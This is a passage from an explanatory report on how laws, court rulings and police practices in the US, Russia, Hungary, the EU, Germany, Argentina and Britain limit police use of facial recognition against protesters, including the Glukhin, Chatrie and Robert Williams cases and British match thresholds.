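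The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the arrangement in April 2025, shortly before the press exposed it. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that a councillor then proposed to legalise it but withdrew the plan in August. The 2022 limits therefore remained in force, and the police had publicly promised to obey them.

Emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through records requests suggest that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde at least as late as November 2025 so that he could find suspects, according to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). In one email that month, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Wollenweber complained about the officers, but the department dismissed the complaints, saying that sending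 a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, and he infers that it continued into 2026. But Lagarde told reporters that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips about people they were looking for.

Nobody has shown that Project NOLA has searched for protesters. Lagarde says that he tracks violent offenders and asks police for a case number with every request. He also says that owners who dislike the system can unplug their cameras. But he decides who goes on the hot lists, including people no agency has asked him to find. The network keeps its recordings for 30 days and can search them for any face, and many of its cameras are in the French Quarter. Because the network is private, open-records laws do not apply to it as they do to the police. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared the arrangement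 to a "shell game" that lets police avoid the constitutional limits on tracking people.

Kirkpatrick favours having the city build and regulate its own system instead. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public that the idea had stalled because people feared other agencies would take the system over. "Nothing in a city ordinance could protect people", she said, if state or federal officials came for it. Bolts, a magazine on local politics, raised the same concern, and the councillor who withdrew the proposal cited a new state law on immigration enforcement. An ordinance can restrict how the city's own police use a watchlist, but not building one also prevents other agencies from taking it over.

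### State laws and their protest clauses

A state law also applies to neighbouring police forces. Leander's police could help Austin's because only Austin had a ban, and a Texas-wide law would have applied to both forces. In Massachusetts, The Markup (2021) found that police in Easthampton believed their city's ban let them use matches from other law enforcement agencies. Northampton's police chief thought his officers could also use matches from businesses, although Chad Marlow of the ACLU said there were "no carve-outs in the law". Later that year, a state law took effect that requires police throughout Massachusetts to get a court order for most searches.

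At least 15 states now restrict police use of facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Under Massachusetts law, police need only persuade a judge that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation. Montana's stricter 2023 law generally requires a warrant. Maine lets police request a search only if they have probable cause to believe that the person in the picture committed a serious crime, and courts cannot admit results that officers obtained unlawfully. Maryland's 2024 law requires no warrant but limits searches to a list of mostly serious offences.

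Restricting searches to serious crimes may protect marchers more than requiring a judge's approval. Police could probably convince a judge that a search was relevant to an offence such as blocking a road, but in Maine they could not search unless the offence was serious enough. The restriction does not help marchers whom police accuse of assault, as they did Derrick Ingram in New York.

Some states also restrict the use of facial recognition on political activity. Washington's 2020 law forbids agencies to apply it to people because of their political views or their participation in a lawful event. The law also forbids using it "to create a record describing any individual's exercise of rights" under the First Amendment. That ban would cover a file on who attended a march, even if nobody used the file. Maryland's weaker clause stops police from searching for people engaged in constitutionally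 protected activity unless officers reasonably suspect them of a crime.

Neither clause seems to have led to a court ruling for a protester. Police may be obeying the clauses, or they may be breaking them without anyone knowing, since a marcher who is never charged has no reason to ask. BridgeDetroit reports that New Jersey requires prosecutors to tell defendants when police used facial recognition, which at least helps people who end up in court.

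### The fire marshal and the Columbia protester

In New York, prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence ended a case that began with a prohibited search. On 20 April 2024 a man reported that someone had attacked him during a pro-Palestinian protest at Columbia University. Police had a picture of the suspect from surveillance video, but their facial recognition software found no match. Under the department's policy, officers may compare a face only with arrest and parole photographs, unless one of two senior officials approves a wider search. The rule had worked up to that point, because the software could not match a young man who had no arrest photograph.

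The police then put the picture on social media. On 3 June a New York fire marshal, who has police powers, ran it through the fire department's Clearview AI account. The software found similar faces from around the world, including that of a red-haired student at a 2022 high school graduation north of the city. The marshal emailed the result to a detective, who replied that he was watching a video of the graduation. Just over two hours after the marshal's first email, the detective had a name, Zuhdi Ahmed, and a date of birth.

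The marshal also obtained Ahmed's driving licence photograph, which state law generally allows officials to release only with a court order. The police altered the length of the neck in the picture and put it in a photo line-up, and the complainant picked Ahmed. Prosecutors charged him with a felony and a misdemeanour but later dropped the felony.

Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the rest on 17 June 2025. In her opinion, published on FindLaw as *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, she wrote that the search clearly violated police policy and that the detective had tacitly approved it. Neither side disputed that the police would not have identified Ahmed without the search and the licence photograph, and no other evidence connected him to the incident.

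But she dismissed the case on speedy-trial grounds, not because of the search. New York prosecutors must hand over the evidence before they can declare themselves ready for trial, and these prosecutors had not obtained the fire department's records. They argued that the records belonged to another agency. The judge answered that the marshal had been doing police work, so the prosecutors were responsible for his files too. Their declarations of readiness were therefore invalid, and the speedy-trial clock had kept running. She charged them with 187 days of delay, which exceeded the limit of 183.

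The rules on disclosure and delay freed Ahmed because his lawyers noticed the fire department's role before the prosecutors did. If the prosecutors had been a week quicker, they could have taken the case to trial, where his lawyers would have had to attack the search some other way. The police policy gave him no remedy, but it made the search look irregular, which made the missing records more important to his defence.

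Morales's reasoning could help other defendants, although other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision. If an outside agency runs face searches for the police, prosecutors may have to produce that agency's records as well. The argument would be harder to make about Project NOLA, which has no police powers. The Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers represented Ahmed, sued the fire department the next month for records of its other face searches.

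New York police have also used other methods to find protesters. Three months after the search for Ahmed, activists threw red paint over a statue at Columbia. The Intercept's *NYPD Used High-Tech Surveillance to Find Gaza Paint Splatter Protester, Docs Show* (2026) describes the considerable resources police put into the investigation.

### Detroit's agreement with Robert Williams

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without any policy. In 2019 they used it on video of a theft from a Shinola shop and matched the thief to Robert Williams, a Black man who was not involved. Officers showed six photographs, including his, to a Shinola employee who had seen the video but had not witnessed the theft. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him.

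Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners approved its first facial recognition policy in 2019. Police could use the software only for violent crimes and home invasions, not at protests, and could not arrest someone based on a match alone. But officers could satisfy the arrest rule without any other checks by putting the matched person in a line-up and making the arrest if a witness chose that person. In February 2023, after a false match, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant.

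Williams's lawyer, Phil Mayor, explained in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that the software returns somebody who resembles the culprit, and the witness naturally picks the photograph that looks most like the culprit. He called the result a "rigged lineup".

Williams sued in 2021 and settled in June 2024. The main terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

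- Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a match alone or a match plus a line-up. They need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence already points to the suspect. The line-up may not include a picture that the software produced.
- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect presents the pictures one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the software.
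- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. Their report must describe anything in the image that could make the match unreliable, and must go to prosecutors if they bring charges.
- The department had to audit its cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a match preceded an arrest or warrant. If it found no independent evidence, it had to tell the prosecutor.

The report on a match must also give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds six pictures of a man but the software returned only one, he may just happen to resemble the suspect in that one.

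These rules are in the department's own manual, but Detroit also promised in the settlement to follow them, and the court can enforce that promise until 28 June 2028. Police can normally rewrite a policy once their board agrees, and a breach leads at most to internal discipline. Under the settlement, if the police break the rules, Williams can file a motion in the existing case asking the judge to order them to comply, without bringing a new lawsuit or proving that the police violated the constitution. Until that date, the city also may not weaken any protection that it added or changed after he sued, and it must show the ACLU of Michigan any amendment it proposes.

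Detroit's results so far are good. Its police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. BridgeDetroit calculated that the 2025 total was 91% lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributed the fall to the new rules. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the week before Christmas lists three murders, three robberies and three aggravated assaults as the reasons for the year's nine searches. One search produced a lead, and none broke the policy.

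The police are reporting on themselves, though, and all nine searches were for Black men. The department says it has finished the audit but did not give BridgeDetroit a summary when asked, so the public cannot tell how many people police arrested on a match without independent evidence. The Michigan State Police can also run facial recognition searches for other forces, and Detroit says its reports include those it requests. When BridgeDetroit tried to check this, the state police wanted $1,000 to produce the records.

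The agreement helps protesters mainly through rules written for other purposes. Detroit police may not use facial recognition on live or recorded video or on phones. They can search a still image, including one taken from a video, but only when investigating a violent crime or first-degree home invasion. So they could not scan faces at a station entrance, as the Metropolitan Police did in May 2026, or use the technology to identify a marcher who had blocked a road. They could still use it to search for a marcher suspected of a serious assault.

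The manual also has a protest clause, headed "First Amendment Events", which bars police from searching for people "based solely on" their political views or their participation in a lawful event. The word "solely", which Washington's law does not use, weakens the clause because an officer can nearly always name a second reason. But an officer who breaks the policy faces dismissal, and if the breach involves this clause, the department must tell the mayor, the council's leaders and the board within 24 hours.

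The settlement protects Detroit's protest rule less well than it protects the rules on line-ups. The ban on weakening the manual covers only what changed after April 2021, and the first policy already restricted use at protests in 2019. Detroit could therefore probably ask the board to loosen the protest rule before 2028. Only Williams or the city can take a breach to the judge, so a protester would need to persuade Williams's lawyers to act for her. No protester seems to have tested the rule.

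### The Supreme Court's geofence ruling

The US Constitution, unlike a city ordinance or a settlement with one police force, binds federal agents as well as local police, including the agents who use Mobile Fortify. Its Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to carry out a search. The Supreme Court has not decided whether running someone's face through a database counts as a search.

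On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided a related question in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which makes a company hand over location data for every phone in a chosen area at a chosen time, and Google's data led them to Okello Chatrie. The court held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search, with Justice Samuel Alito among the dissenters. Chatrie had agreed to let Google record his location, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

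The *Chatrie* ruling extended *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of a suspect's movements over days or months. *Chatrie* involved only a few hours, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). That is about as long as a demonstration, so the government now needs a valid warrant before it can make a company such as Google identify a crowd from its phones. The court left open whether the warrant in this case was specific enough and based on probable cause, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted. Lower courts will decide that, which matters to protesters because a geofence around a march would catch everyone who attended.

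A lawyer for a protester could argue that live facial recognition is the same kind of search. Both methods start with a place and then identify the people there, including people whom nobody suspects. Walking down a street with an uncovered face is at least as ordinary as carrying a phone. The argument would be strongest against a network such as Project NOLA's, which can find every recording of a face over 30 days and so reconstruct someone's movements.

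The government would answer that *Chatrie* concerned company records that no passer-by could see, whereas anyone can see a face in the street. When police compare one photograph with their own arrest pictures, which they already hold lawfully, they learn a name but not a history of movements. On that reasoning, a single comparison after a march might not count as a Fourth Amendment search, even though it could tell police who had been there.

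It is unclear whether any court has yet applied *Chatrie* to facial recognition. To raise the argument, a defendant must first learn that police used facial recognition on him, and in most states prosecutors do not have to tell him.

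## What have courts and laws in other countries stopped?

In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russian police had violated a peaceful demonstrator's rights by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. British and American courts have so far left that question open. The European ruling changed nothing in Russia, which had stopped communicating with the court more than a year earlier. Hungary threatened to use facial recognition on people who attended a banned Pride march, but the police fined nobody there. In Hamburg, a regulator ordered police to delete a database of protesters' faces. The regulator lost in court, but the police later deleted the database. In Buenos Aires, judges suspended a city-wide system in 2022, and it was still off at the end of 2025.

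### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

In August 2019, Moscow police arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. On 23 August, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov, holding a banner that said Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Pictures and a video appeared on a public Telegram channel, where a police anti-extremism unit found them. Nothing in them identified Glukhin, but by 26 August the unit had his name and home address. On 30 August, officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later they arrested him at a metro station. Glukhin said the officers told him the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

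Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283).

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred from the circumstances that police had used facial recognition to identify the protester Nikolay Glukhin. He could not prove it, because Russian law does not require police to record their use of the technology or tell the person concerned. Police had identified him, a stranger to them, in less than two days and never explained how. The Russian government had not denied using the software, and it cited the decree on metro cameras as part of its legal basis. The judges also relied on a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, which found that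 police often traced protesters this way but did not mention it in their paperwork. The court's approach would help protesters elsewhere, such as the observers in Maine, who could not prove that agents had scanned them.

The judges first considered the fine under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. They doubted that anyone could have foreseen that a cardboard figure would count as a "quickly (de)assembled object". They also found that the punishment would have been unnecessary even if the law had been clear, because Glukhin had not blocked anything, caused damage or endangered anyone. His only offence was failing to give notice, and the Russian courts had not considered whether he was expressing an opinion.

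On Article 8, which protects private life, the judges had strong doubts about the Russian rules, which allowed police to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings. The rules did not limit when police could use the software or whom they could target, and the government pointed to no system of approval or supervision. The judges instead based their decision on whether the measures were necessary, after assuming that police were pursuing the legitimate aim of preventing crime.

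The judges based their answer on how intrusive the search was and how minor the offence was. They held that identifying someone from a picture with facial recognition software needs a high level of justification, and that live scanning needs the highest. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the court treats as especially sensitive. His offence was an unannounced one-man demonstration, which Russian law did not class as a crime. The judges found no "pressing social need" for either the search of the Telegram pictures or the live scanning, and ruled unanimously that Russia had violated both articles.

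The judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* said they were not deciding whether police may use facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024) concludes from the case that the court considers the technology highly intrusive but compatible with fundamental rights if there are detailed rules and safeguards against abuse. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had gone further in 2020, recommending that states never use it to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly. The judges quoted that recommendation at length but did not adopt it. A government could therefore argue that its own rules are better than Russia's, or that it was looking for someone who had thrown a bottle. Such arguments would be much harder to make about a marcher who had done nothing more than Glukhin did.

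The European Court of Human Rights awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in legal costs. Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, ten months before the ruling. The court could still hear the case because the events happened before that date, and it held that Russia still had a duty to cooperate. But a law Russia passed in June 2022 bars enforcement of the court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, and this one became final in October 2023. Anyone whom Russian police have scanned at a protest since 16 September 2022 cannot take a complaint about it to the court.

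Meanwhile Moscow had expanded live facial recognition from about 3,000 cameras in 2017 to all of its roughly 175,000 cameras by September 2020, and by 2022 the city had more than 220,000. OVD-Info counted 219 cases in 2018 of police detaining people for a protest after it was over, and reported that the practice became widespread from 2020. Officers took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. Police had up to a year to bring the usual protest charge, so protesters could wait months to learn whether officers would come for them.

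The ruling has more practical value in countries that still accept the court's authority, such as Britain and Hungary. British judges must take it into account, so a marcher who argues that a deployment was disproportionate could rely on it.

### Budapest Pride

In March 2025 Hungary became the first EU country to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). Viktor Orbán's government had restricted minors' access to content about homosexuality and gender change through a 2021 "child protection" law. The new rule, section 13/A of the Assembly Act, banned gatherings that displayed such content. Parliament also allowed fines for people who attended and let police use automated facial recognition for any petty offence, including attending a banned march.

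Bluewin's *Record Pride in Budapest could be followed by record penalties* (2025) reported that participants in the 2025 Budapest Pride march risked fines of about €500, which the tax office would collect at once even if they appealed, and that organisers risked up to a year in prison. Gergely Karácsony, the city's liberal mayor, became the main organiser. If police had identified 200,000 people and fined them €500 each, the total would have been €100 million.

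Organisers first estimated that over 200,000 people attended Budapest Pride on 28 June 2025, DW reported, and later put the figure at between 350,000 and 400,000. Police did not intervene on the day. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, confirmed that September that the authorities had taken no action against participants and had imposed no fines. Police said they did not prosecute because of legal uncertainties, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*.

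It is less certain that police identified nobody, because DW also wrote that the authorities had used facial recognition to identify Pride participants "in advance". It is unclear what this means, since the march had not yet happened. Police may have searched pictures from earlier events, or the sentence may be a garbled description of the new law.

Despite this restraint, police banned the next Pride march, in the southern city of Pécs that October. The law, as described in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, exposed people who attended to the same fines. Prosecutors charged Karácsony and the organiser of the Pécs march, Géza Buzás-Hábel, and Hungary's supreme court upheld the 2025 bans.

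A later EU court ruling and a change of government ended the prosecutions and the bans. On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the content restrictions in the child protection law violated EU law, and prosecutors dropped the charges against both men because of the ruling. Orbán had lost the election that month after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's new government took office in May, and the police allowed the Pride march of 27 June 2026 to go ahead.

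The ban was still in force when they did so. Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, interviewed Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, who pointed out that police had banned one march and allowed the next under the same paragraph of the law. Prosecutors had cited the EU ruling, but Budapest's police chief said only that police had found no ground for a ban. Hegyi suspected that police had followed the government's wishes both times, in which case a future government could have the marches banned again.

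Amnesty International Hungary, the Helsinki Committee and four other groups had asked the government that month to repeal section 13/A and the fines. They also wanted the pre-2025 law on facial recognition restored, followed by a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify a face search, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

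*Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reported that Hungary's parliament amended the child protection law on 13 October 2026 by 139 votes to 51. *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* (Boland, 2026) reported that the amended law protects minors from material that can seriously harm their development and no longer singles out LGBTQ+ content. This removes most of the basis for banning Pride, because section 13/A refers back to that content. It is unclear whether parliament also repealed section 13/A or the wider power to search faces. The wider power does not depend on the child protection law, so if it survives, police could use it on people at any march they ban for another reason.

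### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Hungary passed its law the month after the EU began restricting police use of live facial recognition. Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the comparison. Article 26 sets looser rules for searches of earlier recordings.

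| | Live scanning in public places | Searching recordings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What police may use it for | Finding particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of terrorism; finding suspects in listed crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Searches linked to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person |
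| Who must approve it | A court or independent administrative authority, in advance | A court or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours |
| Exception to approval | In urgent cases police can start first, but must apply within 24 hours | Police need no approval for the first identification of a suspect, if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | Originally 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 December 2027 |

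If the court or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the results. Police can use the exceptions for live scanning only if their country has passed its own law allowing them, and then only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The Act therefore requires outside approval, which British law does not. It also covers fewer crimes than the Metropolitan Police's rules, and its list does not include missing a court date, the reason for all three arrests at the Met's protest deployment in May 2026.

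Attending a banned Pride march is not on the EU AI Act's list of offences that can justify live facial recognition, so scanning the marchers live to fine them would have violated Article 5. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, described Hungary as on a "collision course" with the Act. Three civil liberties organisations, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, challenged the Hungarian law.

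But Article 5 would probably not have applied if Hungarian police had filmed the march and searched the faces the following week. The rules for searching recordings had not yet taken effect, and because of the proposed delay police may still not have to follow them. Older EU law did apply, including a 2016 directive that lets police process biometric data only where it is "strictly necessary". In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a law on police facial recognition should name the types of crime it covers and exclude petty ones. Hungary had done the opposite, though the board's guidelines do not bind national parliaments.

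Once the weaker rules apply, they will leave police considerable freedom after a march. An officer with video of someone breaking a window could search for that person's face without asking anyone, however minor the damage, as long as it was a crime. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to any crime, such as identifying a whole crowd to see who came. Whether that ban would have covered Pride depends partly on whether a petty offence, which Hungarian law treats separately from crimes, counts as a "criminal offence" under the Act.

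No court seems to have answered these questions, because the Hungarian police never fined anyone based on a face search. The size of the crowd, the legal doubts the police cited and the later change of government may all have mattered more than the AI Act. The prosecutions of the organisers ended because of an EU ruling on discrimination and free access to information about LGBTQ+ people, so the prosecutors did not need to decide whether the police could lawfully scan a crowd.

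### Hamburg's face database

Large crowds protested against the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017, and there were serious riots. The police set up a special investigation called "Black Block" and collected video and pictures. *Face recognition after G20* (2019) puts the police's own material alone at 3.57 terabytes. From November 2017, a program called Videmo computed templates of the faces in the collection and stored them in a reference database. Investigators could then use a picture of a suspect to search the rest of the footage for the same face.

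To look for one rioter in this way, the police needed templates of everyone the software could detect, including peaceful marchers and passing residents. In August 2018, Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, formally objected to creating such profiles without any suspicion, storing them indefinitely and repeatedly comparing them with the faces of suspects. The police carried on, and on 18 December 2018 he ordered them to delete the database. The order, published by his office as HmbBfDI (2018), covers only the "mathematical models" of faces.

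The police could therefore have kept all the footage and recomputed the templates. In Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro's *Mündliche Verhandlung zum Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware*, Caspar argued that investigators had managed before the summit by looking at pictures themselves, and that only a legislature could decide whether police may build biometric profiles of a crowd.

The order did not stop the searches. Hamburg's interior senator, the minister responsible for the police, challenged it in court, and in the following nine months the police ran 92 more searches, bringing the total to 782. According to the same article, the city's government was already taking away the commissioner's "sharpest sword", presumably his power to issue binding orders, before the court had ruled.

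Hamburg's administrative court (VG Hamburg) overturned the order on 23 October 2019. According to Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20*, the court held that the commissioner had no power to review the database's legal basis, and that a general provision in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was enough to permit it. This was a more permissive view than the British Court of Appeal took a year later in *Bridges*, even though the Hamburg investigators stored everybody's templates for years and the cameras in Cardiff deleted unmatched ones at once.

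Caspar asked a higher court for permission to appeal. By 28 May 2020 the police had deleted the database, and *Polizei Hamburg* (2020) reports that they told him so. He had also raised concerns about how they logged access to it. No court had required the deletion, which came almost three years after the summit, when the investigation had had plenty of time to use the data. His pressure may have helped, but it is impossible to rule out that the police deleted the database because they no longer needed it.

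The deletion still helped the people in the footage, because officers could no longer compare a new suspect's face with those templates. But there was no ruling that would stop Hamburg's police from building another such database after the next large protest. It is unclear whether the police also deleted the recordings.

### The fugitive search in Buenos Aires

In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition to find fugitives. Local law allowed the system to search only for people on Conarc, the national register of fugitives. The city obtained their photographs and biometric data from Renaper, the national identity registry, which holds data on the whole population. According to a resolution by Argentina's public prosecutors, Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the city agreed to destroy the data in front of a registry official once it no longer needed them.

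These limits had no effect on what data the city of Buenos Aires requested. A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), sued, and Judge Roberto Gallardo investigated how the city had used its access. He found that it had obtained biometric data on millions of people who were not wanted. They included politicians, trade unionists, human rights leaders, judges and journalists, according to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*. In April 2022 he ordered the city to suspend the system. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* reported that he called the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary" over the detention of a woman who should not have been on the fugitive list.

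The human rights organisation CELS gives a smaller figure for the people the city searched for on the street, as distinct from those whose data it obtained. CELS told Canal Abierto (*Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño*, 2023) that the city had illegally used the system to look for more than 15,000 people who were not on the register, and blamed the lack of oversight. Neither figure shows that police used the cameras at a particular demonstration. But a trade union leader whose face is in the system can be found at a march as easily as anywhere else, and a search for fugitives had no lawful need for her data.

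The judges treated privacy and data protection as collective rights. The plaintiffs only had to be, or represent, people whose presence in the city exposed them to the system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. An American federal court would have required them to show a threat to themselves in particular.

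The city won Gallardo's removal from the case in July 2022, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported, but his findings stood. On 7 September 2022 another first-instance ruling, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), declared the system unconstitutional, and in April 2023 the city lost its appeal.

The suspension stopped the city from switching the system back on. The city's justice and security ministry had told the court that the system was not running, and the Buenos Aires court of first instance (2022) gave this as a reason for granting the order, since suspending a system that was already off would not harm the public interest. Halting cameras that police were using every day, and that had led to recent arrests, would have been a harder decision.

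Even so, the city's system was still suspended at the end of December 2025, more than three and a half years after Gallardo's order, according to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025). No other ruling described here has kept police cameras off for so long. It is unclear whether anything has changed since.

The ruling stopped the fugitive system in the capital but did not protect people in the rest of Argentina. When Gallardo issued his order, the mayor of Mar del Plata, a coastal city, was promoting the same kind of system there, and a council committee had approved it. Brodersen reported that several provinces were expanding their systems by the end of 2025, with little regulation or official information. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (August 2026) also describes mass surveillance in Argentina as expanding.

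## Do thresholds, deletion, audit logs and human checks protect protesters?

Judges in Buenos Aires switched off a police facial recognition system, but courts have seldom done this, so protesters usually depend on how police operate the software. A strict threshold and careful human checks reduce wrongful accusations, but they don't protect a peaceful protester whom the software identifies correctly. Deletion, audit logs and disclosure could help that protester, though police have used or overlooked gaps in each.

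### The threshold British police raised and then lowered

In September 2024 Britain's police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review for the Home Office that the software they used to search the Police National Database was biased by race, sex and age. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, according to Wilding and Boffey, who drew on the police chiefs' documents.

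The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The public found out in December 2025, more than a year later. The council and the Home Office refused to say what threshold was then in use.

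Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests. At that volume, the higher threshold would cut the number of searches that return a candidate to follow up from about 14,000 a month to about 3,500.

The published figures do not show how many of the lost leads were right, but the test results allow a rough estimate, assuming the council chose 0.9 on the scale of the software's maker, Cognitec. At that setting the software found 92% of the people who were in the test database and returned no strangers. If 14% of real searches still produced a match, then about 15% (0.14 / 0.92) were for people in the database. The lower threshold would have found nearly all of them, so the other 41 points of the original 56% were searches that returned only strangers. On these assumptions, almost three quarters of the searches that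 produced matches at the lower threshold, which forces wanted back, returned only strangers.

The forces could fairly object that the laboratory used sharp photographs. Street footage produces lower scores, so a strict threshold also loses correct matches. If the higher threshold found only a third of the searched people who were in the database, then about 42% of searches were for someone in the database, and only a quarter of the original results were wrong. Police could test this by following up a sample of the lost leads, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

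Police could also have chosen a middle threshold of 0.85. The National Physical Laboratory found that at this setting the software still identified 97.4% of the people in the database and returned a stranger in 0.2% of searches for people who were not in it. Police seem to have used a lower threshold. The *Summary* reports that the software found over 99% of people at the police's operational setting, and the laboratory measured a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below.

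The Home Office has since promised compulsory testing for bias. Testing alone would not have prevented the police chiefs' reversal, because they already had the test results. Nobody outside the police had to agree to the lower threshold, and the data regulator did not know about the problem.

A threshold also leaves the remaining errors less evenly spread across groups. In the laboratory's test, which ran the same number of searches for each group, Black women made up 20% of the strangers who were ranked first when there was no threshold. At a threshold of 0.7 they made up 37%, although every group had fewer false matches.

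A high threshold mainly reduces the risk that police mistake a marcher for someone else, but it does not limit whom they may look for. A clear photograph of a well-known speaker will score far above any threshold, and a strict one makes the result more reliable for an officer who wants to find her. Delhi Police's 80% rule had the same limitation.

### Can a person catch the software's mistakes?

The Home Office responded to the bias mainly by saying that an operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. It said in its *Summary* that these safeguards had always been in place.

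*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested how well passport officers could match photographs to people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training explained which ones.

Choosing from a list produced by software is harder, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person being sought. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. The software listed candidates from a large database of passport photos, and participants had to find the person they were looking for or decide that the person was not there. They made errors on more than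 half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so a police force can improve its checks by using them.

Passport photographs are much better than most pictures from a demonstration. But a detective can look for other evidence, which the study's participants could not.

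The software's answer can also sway the person who checks it. For *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or two different people. Most labels were right, but people made more mistakes on the pairs that were wrongly labelled. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) got a similar result in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, whether volunteers thought the labels came from a computer or a person.

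This weakens the British double check. If two people each accepted 14% of wrong matches independently, only about 2% (0.14 × 0.14) would get past both. But the investigating officer receives a face that an operator has already confirmed, which is very like seeing a label on the screen. The second check may therefore catch far fewer wrong matches than an independent one would.

Fysh and Bindemann also cite research in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces over a long session or under time pressure. Investigators may work under both conditions after a riot, when they have hundreds of faces to check and politicians are demanding arrests.

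In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches, requested by the Home Office. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and that others acted without enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, replied that forces were committed to using it responsibly.

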